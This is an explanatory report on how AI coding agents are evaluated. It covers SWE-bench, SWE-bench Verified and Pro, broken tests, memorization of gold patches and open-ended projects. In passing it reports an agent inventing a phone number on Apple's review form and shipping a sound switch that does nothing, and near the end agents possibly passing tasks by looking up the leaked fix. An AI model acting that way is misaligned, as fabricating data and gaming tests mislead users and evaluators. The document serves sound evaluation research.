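# Can AI coding agents write software? The evidence from SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and open-ended projects

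## What is a coding agent, and what would show that it can write software?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write and change software. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The agent then reads the project's files, edits the code, runs it and tries again if there are errors, often without further help. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples.

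Researchers and companies have tested these agents in two ways. They have run them on benchmarks, which are sets of fixed tasks with automatic grading, and given them big one-off projects, such as building a web browser or a C compiler (a program that turns C code into something a computer can run). Interpreting the results takes some background on how the agents work and how programmers ordinarily check each other's code.

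### How a coding agent works

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and the companies that run the models charge by the token. A model cannot open a file or start a program by itself. It also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so other software, called the harness (or "scaffold"), has to store the conversation and send all of it back with every call. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, defines a coding agent as software that acts as a harness for a language model.

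*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the center of OpenAI's agent, and other coding agents work in much the same way. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a set format for the harness to do something, such as run a command. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model responds with a message and no tool call.

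Take an invented bug. An online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but a customer who spent exactly $50 had to pay for delivery. A programmer hands the complaint to an agent, and the run might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model the complaint and the list of tools. The model responds with a command to search the project for the word "delivery".
2. The search turns up one file, `checkout.py`. The model's next command opens it.
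3. The file makes delivery free `if total > 50`. An order of exactly 50 is not more than 50, so the customer pays. The model issues an edit that changes `>` to `>=`.
4. The next command runs the project's tests. Fifteen pass and one fails. The failing test places a $50 order and compares the total at checkout with the total on the invoice. Before the edit the two agreed, because both were wrong.
5. The error message points to `invoice.py`, which holds a second copy of the rule under the name "shipping", so the search had missed it. The model issues the same edit there.
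6. The tests run again and all sixteen pass. The model produces a short summary for the programmer, and the loop ends.

The complaint didn't mention invoices. A chatbot that printed one corrected line and stopped would have left the shop with two different totals, but the agent ran the code and got an error to work from. Lecture slides from UT Austin show the same step in Claude Code, where the harness runs the tests and adds the line "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s" to the text the model uses to choose its next move.

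The harness supplies the model's tools. Most coding agents have a dozen or more by Willison's count, and the most powerful tools let the model run almost any command or program. The harness also supplies standing instructions, which can be hundreds of lines long, and limits what the model may do. Codex, for instance, gives the model a description of which folders it may write to and when it needs the user's permission.

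A model can only take in so much text at once, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls on a single request, enough to use up the space. When the record gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so an agent on a very long job works partly from a condensed account of what it did earlier.

According to Willison, a basic version of all this takes a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes much more work. How much the difference matters has to be measured, but it complicates every score. Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Terminal Agents*, a survey of command-line agents, that an agent's behavior depends jointly on the model, the harness and the environment. A headline like "model X scored 60%" describes the result of running that model in a particular harness with a particular budget.

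### How programmers change and check software

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which holds its files and the history of every change to them. When somebody writes up the customer's complaint for the programmers, the write-up is called an issue. The agent's two edits together are called a patch. In a typical open-source project, the author of a patch must open a pull request to get it into the shared code. The maintainers (the people responsible for the project) read the patch, sometimes ask for changes, and then merge it or turn it down.

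Tests, which are themselves small pieces of code, do much of the routine checking. A unit test runs one part of the program and checks that the result is right, for example that delivery on a $50 order is free. A regression test checks that a new change has not broken something that already worked, as the test that compared checkout with invoice did here. Many projects also use continuous integration, a service that automatically runs the tests on every proposed change and shows the maintainers the result.

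Coding benchmarks often take an issue that people have already fixed, give the agent the repository as it stood before the fix, and grade its patch with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works. The original human-written fix, known as the gold patch, serves as the reference solution.

This makes grading easy and consistent, but tests only check what somebody thought to write down. All sixteen of the shop's tests passed while it was overcharging customers. Tests also don't measure how well a patch is written. The agent in the example left the same rule in two places, the duplication that had hidden the second mistake, and a careful maintainer might well send the patch back and ask for a single shared rule. An uglier patch, with a special exception for orders of exactly $50, would pass the same tests.

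### Four meanings of "can write software"

People who disagree about whether agents can write software are often talking about different jobs.

The narrowest task is fixing a reported fault in existing code, as in the shop example. The right change may be only a few lines long. SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, consists of real issues of this sort from open-source projects. A high score is good evidence that an agent can repair software, but rather weak evidence that it can design it, because other people had already designed the programs.

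An agent may also have to complete a technical job with a definite end state that a script can check, such as configuring a network, analyzing a data file or getting an old program running. Terminal-Bench tests agents on jobs of this kind. Its first release had 80 of them, each with its own environment, a solution that humans had verified and a set of tests. One job was to build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) from source code. Many of the jobs involve using a computer the way programmers do, but little programming in the usual sense.

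Building a whole program differs from smaller tasks because the agent has to choose the structure and work within its own earlier decisions as the code grows. The compiler and browser projects provide evidence on this, as does *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), which presents a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI where agents rebuild existing programs without access to the original source code. Even in these projects, someone has usually decided in advance what the program should do. A C compiler has a detailed specification (a statement of the required behavior precise enough to check), and an agent that copies a program can aim to match the original. Most commercial software starts from a much vaguer description.

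Finally, a coding agent should write code that other people will accept and maintain. The code should be readable, follow the project's conventions and not cause trouble a year later. Tests measure little of this, so the evidence has to come from maintainers who read patches, or from grading criteria that maintainers write. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses maintainer-written criteria. Its score combines many criteria for whether a patch is fit to merge, and a patch that fails any blocking criterion gets zero. Cognition has a commercial interest because it sells a coding agent, Devin, but it still describes software engineering by agents as "far from solved", because models struggle to infer what the user wants and to respect unstated constraints.

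The same agent can do well on one of these abilities and poorly on another. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports on SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark that puts agents in a simulated software company. In each of its 101 assignments, the requirements are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for whether a change worked, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Part of this large gap arises because an agent can pass most of the tests on every assignment and still finish none of them.

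### Benchmarks and open-ended projects

A benchmark has many tasks and one automatic way of grading them. The usual result is a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's work passes all the tests. Anyone with the budget can run another model on the same tasks and compare the results. In an open-ended project, an agent works toward one goal, usually in a single run or a few, and people then examine what it produced.

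Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, make the most careful attempt to define the second kind. They look for five features: a real setting with live users or services, work that would take a person days or weeks, very few tasks, permission for humans to step in when something irrelevant blocks the agent, and a close reading of the agent's logs instead of a single score. They do not require all five, and they count the C compiler even though the agents built it in a sandbox cut off from the outside world.

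In their own experiment, the researchers told an agent to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost roughly $1,000. Development and submission took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times, but the researchers blamed the agent for only one of these, when it lost track of login details it already had. The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review form, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. A pass/fail grade based on whether the app was published would have been a pass and missed both problems.

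The weakness of such projects is that the evidence comes from a single run. Kapoor and colleagues accept that they cannot cleanly rank models, because luck in a particular run can matter more than the difference between two agents. A success shows that something is possible under favorable conditions, but not how often it would happen. Measuring that could take a few hundred runs, and a single attempt at the compiler cost about $20,000.

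Benchmarks and open-world evaluations can overlap. Epoch AI presents MirrorCode as a benchmark, while Kapoor and colleagues list it among their open-world evaluations. Both descriptions seem reasonable, since its grading is automatic and its tasks are very long.

### The position in late 2026

Coding benchmarks go out of date quickly. For a while, every company that released a model quoted its score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench from August 2024. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The company had found that some tests were faulty and that the benchmark was contaminated, as every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Ganhotra (2026), in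 *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, treats this reversal as the most visible case of a wider problem and argues that no leaderboard should be trusted unless its owners publish audits of its tests.

The leading models are some way from a perfect score on newer, harder benchmarks. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9, scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tested seven models on 100 tasks written by practicing engineers. The typical request was 148 words, and the typical reference solution changed 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3%, but on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit on all five of its attempts. Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so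 the scores are a poor guide to how well agents do everyday work.

Anthropic also reports results that no benchmark covers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's account of its own products, credits the new models with helping its engineers finish software migrations (moving a system from one technology to another) that would otherwise have been infeasible.

The research organization METR tracks the trend with the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed half the time. On METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*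 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot in November with tasks that should take people far longer, and found some abilities still improving exponentially, by Newsroom America's account. Models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

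## What does SWE-bench test, and how high have scores gone?

SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a coding agent can resolve real issues from open-source projects on GitHub. Two later versions use the same basic method. SWE-bench Verified leaves out tasks that reviewers thought unfair, and SWE-bench Pro has larger tasks. Companies that quote a SWE-bench score usually mean one of these two versions.

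### How a resolved issue becomes a task

Each task comes from a merged pull request that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, which suggests that the contributor wrote a check for the fix. The researchers use the changes to the tests as the hidden tests and everything else as the gold patch.

They then ran the tests on the old code, added the gold patch and ran them again. They kept the task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second, because otherwise the tests could not show whether a patch had fixed the program.

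The agent gets the repository as it stood before the fix and the text of the issue, but not the discussion that led to the original fix. When the agent has finished, the grader applies its patch and runs two groups of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is in place. They check that the agent fixed the problem.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the gold patch. These are the regression tests.

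The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. A patch that fails one test out of a hundred gets no credit.

In the original set, the median task has 51 tests for existing behavior, but 60% of tasks have only one test of whether the agent resolved the issue (a "fail-to-pass" test). The other 40% have two or more.

### A real task: the newline in the username

The task django__django-11099 comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites in Python. The issue is titled "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". Django checks each new username against a pattern that permits only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, but it still accepted names that ended with a newline, the invisible character that the Enter key produces.

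The bug is the `$` in the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `^` marks the start of the name, the square brackets list the permitted characters, and the `$` is meant to mark the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so the check accepted names that ended with one. Python's `\Z` matches only at the true end of the text.

An agent that searches the repository for the validator's name will find the file `validators.py`, where two classes (self-contained blocks of code) hold the same pattern. One handles usernames in plain English letters and the other handles usernames in any alphabet. The gold patch, which OpenAI reprints in its case against SWE-bench Verified, makes the same change in both places:

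```diff
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

A fail-to-pass test for this issue has to give Django a name that ends in a newline and check that Django rejects it. The old code accepts the name and fails the test, while the new code rejects it and passes. Pass-to-pass tests can confirm that Django still accepts ordinary names. An agent that corrected only one of the two classes would fail if the tests covered both. An agent that removed the newline and accepted the name might satisfy some users, but it would fail a test that requires Django to reject the name.

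This task is easy. The issue text suggests using `\Z`, so the agent has little to diagnose. Many other tasks are about as small. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines.

### The original 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and filtered them down to 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long. The average repository has about 438,000 lines of code in 3,000 files, not counting tests, and the average gold patch adds or removes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files. Much of the difficulty is finding where to make a fairly small change.

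In the first tests, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Unlike today's coding agents, the models could not open files or run anything. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue and pasted as many as would fit into the prompt, and the model had to write its patch in one go. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens, the search missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. Claude 2 still solved only 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files, so the search was only part of the problem. More than half of its patches in the main test were so badly formed that the grader could not apply them.

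Agents that could explore the code did better. By August 2024 the best had reached 20% on the full set, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark to judge how much its models could do on their own, and suspected that some of the unsolved tasks were impossible.

### SWE-bench Verified

One of OpenAI's examples comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user complained that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test passes only if the program shows a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the maintainers chose while discussing the fix. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the agent can't see that discussion, so the agent could do everything the user asked and still fail.

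To find such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the 2,294, with three working separately on each. They rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed any task that even one reviewer rated 2 or 3 on either question, along with tasks that had other major faults. This eliminated 68.3% of the reviewed tasks. OpenAI conceded that it had probably discarded some good ones, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for a cleaner test. It selected 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the longest ones as it could, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

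The reviewers also estimated that a developer would need under 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for 259, and over an hour for 45. They did not time developers doing the tasks, and their estimates assume a developer who can work out the solution. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to fail some of the tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, against 16% on the original with the same harness. Part of the gain came from the new set's higher share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as you would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty.

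Scores climbed quickly over the next year. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported 65% with mini-SWE-agent, a harness written in 100 lines of Python, so a model no longer needed an elaborate harness to do well. The best published result was 74.9% around August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to 80.9% that November, in Anthropic's own tests. VentureBeat listed its nearest competitors between 76% and 78%, already too close together for the benchmark to distinguish them well.

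When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores had risen only six points in the previous six months. But by June, Anthropic was reporting 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, or all but about 22 of the 500 tasks. That is remarkably high for a set with known faulty tests, and contamination makes it hard to say how much of the late rise came from better programming.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three parts. Anyone can download the 731 public tasks. Scale AI withholds another 858 similar tasks so that it can later check whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones. The other 276 come from private code that it bought from startups, and it publishes scores on these tasks but not the tasks themselves.

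The tasks are considerably larger than before. The average gold patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, and Deng and colleagues left out every change of fewer than ten lines, so the Django task would not have qualified. They also took at most 100 tasks from any one repository, to stop a model from gaining much by being good at a single project. While the earlier sets use only Python, the public part of Pro also covers Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that now tracks Pro scores on its public dashboard.)

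Scale AI tried to limit contamination in two ways. The startups' code was never on the open web, which is a strong protection. For the public and held-out parts, Scale AI chose repositories with licenses such as the GPL, which generally require people who distribute a modified version to share their code on the same terms. It hoped these licenses would deter AI companies from training on the code. This protection is weaker, because anyone can still download the code. OpenAI later found some contamination in Pro, though much less than in Verified.

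Scale AI's staff also wrote a new problem statement for each task rather than relying on what a user had written in an issue. They added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests would call.

One example task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. The site was getting its book data mainly from Amazon and one other source, and some records were incomplete. The agent must add Google Books as a fallback, including a new function called `stage_from_google_books` in a specified file. The program must consult Google only if the book has a 13-digit identification number, Amazon could not match it, and the request has two particular settings switched on. If Google returns several matches for one book, the program must log a warning and skip that book.

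This is much closer to a day's work for a programmer than swapping `$` for `\Z`. It requires changes to several files, and the agent must connect an outside service to an existing system without damaging its records. But somebody has already decided how the feature should behave and where its main parts should go.

Deng and colleagues measured how much the extra instructions matter. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with everything provided, but 8.4% with only the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to the tests, which require particular names and behavior and so reject other valid solutions. That is surely part of the reason, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the rejected patches would have worked for a user. The researchers acknowledge that the normal setting measures whether a model can carry out detailed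 instructions, not whether it can resolve an ambiguous request.

### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

When SWE-bench Pro came out, the best models were scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified and about 23% on Pro. The top score on the public part of Pro then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Models improved a great deal in that time, but the two figures come from different conditions. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on its medium setting, with at most 50 turns (rounds of the agent loop) and $2 to spend on each task. On its high setting, it scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% in Scale AI's main results, which did not have the $2 cap. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists later runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. If other models benefit from looser limits as much as GPT-5 did, those limits might account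 for about 16 of the 57 points.

Deng and colleagues used a language model to sort GPT-5's failures under the tight limits. In 394 of 541 failed attempts, the agent never submitted a patch, usually because it misused its tools. An agent that submits no patch scores zero even if it understood the bug, so scores could rise quickly once models became better at operating a harness.

The 80.3% comes from Anthropic's own testing of Mythos 5. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, and The Decoder explains that it can score slightly lower because those safeguards sometimes pass a request to an older model. R&D World (2026) collected the developers' figures in June:

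| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 58.6% |

The models' scores were further apart on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by about seven points on Verified and eleven on Pro.

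The highest score since then on Pro is 89.9%, by Claude Opus 5.5, according to a survey of published results by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Morph last checked the results on September 14, 2026. The survey lists 61.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, as the best result in Scale AI's own standardized runs. The two scores belong to different models, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure how much developers gain from choosing their own harness. Still, Scale AI's runs suggest a slower climb than the headline numbers, with the best public result rising from 43.6% in the 2025 paper to 61.5% about a year later.

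Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51.5% on the startups' code, ten points lower than on the public tasks. Contamination of the public tasks could explain the gap, but so could harder private code, which is how Deng and colleagues explained a similar gap in 2025. The held-out tasks could help show which explanation is right, because they resemble the public ones and no developer has seen them. However, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, does not plan to publish those results on its public leaderboards.

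### Who still reports the scores

For most of 2026, developers were moving from Verified to Pro. OpenAI recommended the change in February. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, reports that Bing Liu, head of research at Scale AI, said Pro was built to address the problems OpenAI had found in Verified. Anthropic published scores on both versions in June. That month LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* page listed results for 32 models, all supplied by the developers and none independently verified. The best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 62.1%. By September the list had grown to 59 models, so developers were still publishing Pro scores well after the leaders had passed 80%.

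The two leading companies have since moved away from SWE-bench. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro after less than a year, when an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It had recommended Verified for a year and a half. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for the model released in November, lists no score for any version of SWE-bench. Its two coding benchmarks are FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2, and Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the latter. Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, had said in February that "every benchmark has its shelf life" and that people shouldn't be alarmed by this sort of turnover.

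### What the tasks cover and what they leave out

The three versions cover a good deal of ordinary programming: finding a fault in a large, unfamiliar codebase or adding a modest feature, without breaking what already works. Pro also includes security updates, performance improvements and user interface changes. Deng and colleagues say its larger tasks may take a professional hours or days, whereas the reviewers of Verified thought that over 90% of its tasks would take an hour or less. Some widely used languages, including Java, C++ and Rust, hardly feature even in Pro.

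The agent rarely has to make a major design decision, and in SWE-bench Pro it may be given the names of the functions it must write. It also never has to argue that a request is a bad idea, or choose which requests to work on when there isn't time for all of them, because every task comes from a change that the project accepted.

SWE-bench also doesn't test maintenance, because each task ends when the tests have run. Jimenez and colleagues noticed in 2023 that human programmers often improved the surrounding code while fixing an issue, to prevent future problems, whereas the models made the smallest change that would work. Models have changed enormously since then, but the grading rule still gives no credit for those improvements.

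FrontierCode 2.0 tries to grade design and thoroughness as well as correctness. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro, scored 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0 in Cognition's results. The two benchmarks use different scales and tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But a model can evidently pass the hidden tests on most of SWE-bench Pro and still have a lot of room to improve when it is graded on more than whether its code works.

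## How much of a SWE-bench score reflects skill?

Ideally, a SWE-bench score would equal the share of tasks that an agent can solve by its own work. The score is too low if the hidden tests reject working patches, and too high if they accept faulty ones or if the agent remembers the original fix or looks it up. All of these have happened, and researchers have measured most of them at least roughly.

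### Tests that reject working code

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original fix that a working solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the task description. The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

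The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint checks Python code, and part of it draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user opened an issue asking for the diagrams to show the type of each value when the programmer had declared one. The original fix happened to put some of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. The issue never mentions the name, but if an agent gives its function any other name, the test file crashes before checking any diagrams.

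The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the agent is told to fix. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. The agent gets the description of only one issue, which is that the function misses the answer zero in certain cases. But the original pull request fixed this issue and two others, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models correctly add the missing zero and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

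These faults put a rough ceiling on honest scores. They affect 82 tasks (59.4% of 138), or 16.4% of the full 500, so a model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Epoch AI had earlier described the error rate in Verified as relatively low. The two views are compatible, because a benchmark can be good enough for weak models but useless for comparing strong ones. When GPT-4o scored 33.2% in 2024, it failed 334 tasks, so 82 bad tasks could account for at most a quarter of its failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95, so the same 82 tasks could account for most of its failures.

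OpenAI audited tasks that its model tended to fail and did not audit the other 362. This was a sensible way to find unfair failures, but it made the audit poorly suited to finding undeserved passes.

### What the models remembered

Claude Mythos 5 later scored 95.5% on Verified, well above the ceiling. Even if all of its roughly 22 failures were on the 82 flawed tasks, it must have passed about 60 of them. OpenAI had described such tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human.

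OpenAI had already run into a smaller version of this puzzle when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added a setting of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add it in 4.1, but the model was working on an earlier version of the repository, so it most likely knew about the setting from its training data.

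An agent might guess one such name by luck, but 31 successes are hard to explain by guessing alone. (OpenAI doesn't say how many similar tasks GPT-5.2 failed, which would make this easier to judge.) A human Django expert might well remember `edit_only` too. Knowing a popular library's history is useful in ordinary work, but it doesn't help with a feature that nobody has written yet.

To look for memorized tasks more systematically, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task in Verified, GPT-5 received the description, the gold patch and the tests. It had 15 turns to elicit the same details from the other model and could change its approach between turns. A judge model rated how much new information the other model revealed each time. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed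 the answer.

OpenAI published one striking example from each model, and they are not equally convincing.

The best evidence of memorization comes from Gemini 3 Flash. Given only the number of the task about newlines in Django usernames, it produced the issue's description and the whole gold patch, including both changes from `$` to `\Z` and the correct line numbers. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having seen the fix.

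GPT-5.2 received part of the description of another Django task, about login checks, and produced the two lines of code that the real fix added. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model placed the lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for a username supplied under a different label. There, they could make Django reject valid logins. The model seems to have memorized the content of the fix but not its exact position.

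Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines and a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the fix deleted those lines, and GPT-5's question had already described the behavior that the fix removed. A model that had read the old source code and never seen the fix could have given the same answer. The quotes are good evidence that Opus had trained on Astropy but weaker evidence that it had seen the solution.

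OpenAI reports that models do better on problems they have seen in training, but it doesn't estimate how many points this adds or say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite.

Other attempts to measure memorization have the same difficulty. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models identified the relevant file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, against up to 53% on code from outside the benchmark. The gap suggests the models were unusually familiar with SWE-bench's tasks. But 53% is also high, presumably because a bug report often makes it fairly obvious which file is at fault.

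Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, rejects the argument that benchmarks built from public code are invalid because models have trained on the answers. He points out that scores start near zero, which they wouldn't if models simply memorized the solutions. That is a fair reply to the simplest form of the argument, but low early scores are weaker evidence about a model trained in 2026, after the tasks and their solutions had been online for years and widely discussed.

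Developers can also screen their own results for memorization. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer coding benchmark, Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7's results on Verified and Pro and left the suspicious tasks out of its headline figures. On the new benchmark's refactoring tasks (reorganizing code without changing what it does), the patches that passed looked little like the gold patches. However, a model can remember the idea behind a fix without copying its wording, so comparing patches this way can miss a good deal of memorization.

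### Faults in the replacement

When OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of Verified, it noted that no model it tested could reproduce a complete gold patch from Pro. OpenAI then audited Pro and published the results on July 8, 2026.

An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. OpenAI checked these in two ways. In the first, Codex-based agents investigated each task several times, inspecting the repository and running the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This check found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

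It sorted the faults into four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** insist on implementation details that the instructions don't mention, like the function name in the pylint task.
- **Underspecified instructions** leave out something that the tests require and that the agent couldn't reasonably work out.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass.
- **Misleading instructions** point the agent the wrong way or contradict the tests.

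The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of the last kind, from the Open Library project. The instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and this time named no replacement. It had an interest in the decision. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI was releasing a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same week, and that its previous model, GPT-5.5, had trailed Anthropic's best by more than 20 points on Pro. But others without that interest had reached similar conclusions.

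One independent reviewer had warned developers against using Pro in February, the day after OpenAI recommended it. The reviewer had checked 100 randomly chosen tasks with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. In one task, the agent had to let people register on a discussion site with an invitation and no email address, but both of the relevant tests supplied an email address, so an agent could pass them without building the feature.

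The same reviewer found a task where code passes the tests only if it contains a bug. The program should report whether a value is absent from a list. The number 3 does not appear in the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the right answer is "true", but the test expects "false". The original programmers later corrected this mistake, but it remained in the benchmark.

This audit is less thorough than OpenAI's because it relied on one model's judgment and had no panel of engineers, but its random sample is an advantage. OpenAI's filter partly used records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal tests that are too strict than tests that are too weak. The 30% estimate may therefore miss a fair number of tasks that are too easy to pass.

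### Why 80.3% is too high

If an agent could not pass any of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's first review called broken, the highest possible score on Pro would be 72.6%, or 65.9% by the engineers' count. The best model had already scored 80.3%.

Agents can still pass some "broken" tasks. A task with weak tests is easy to pass, though passing it proves little. OpenAI's first review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and its engineers put 9.4% there. If an agent could pass all of these, the ceiling would rise to about 77% on the first count and 75% on the second. Even then, to score 80.3%, the agent would have to pass at least 26 tasks, or 36 on the second count, whose tests or instructions should have made it fail.

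Lucky guesses could explain some of these. Programmers and models both follow naming conventions, so an agent may guess a name that the tests require but the instructions leave out. It might also put two spaces where the instructions specify one, because the surrounding code does.

The model may also have memorized the answer during training, since Pro's public tasks come from code that anyone can download. Finally, the agent may have looked up the answer while working.

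Weak tests also inflate scores on Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of the code that the hidden tests never exercised, and generated plausible but wrong patches. Using both, they managed to strengthen the tests for half of Verified's tasks. The new tests rejected about one in five of the top 30 agents' previously passing patches. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place.

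A stricter test can also be unfair, and some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable. Still, a drop of more than 16 points is about as large as the 16.4% of tasks that OpenAI found too hard to pass fairly. Lenient tests raise scores on the same benchmark where these unfair tasks lower them.

### Looking up the fix

All of these tasks have a published solution. In 2025, SWE-bench users discovered that the repository copies that agents worked on sometimes included later history that the designers had meant to remove, including, in some cases, the fix itself.

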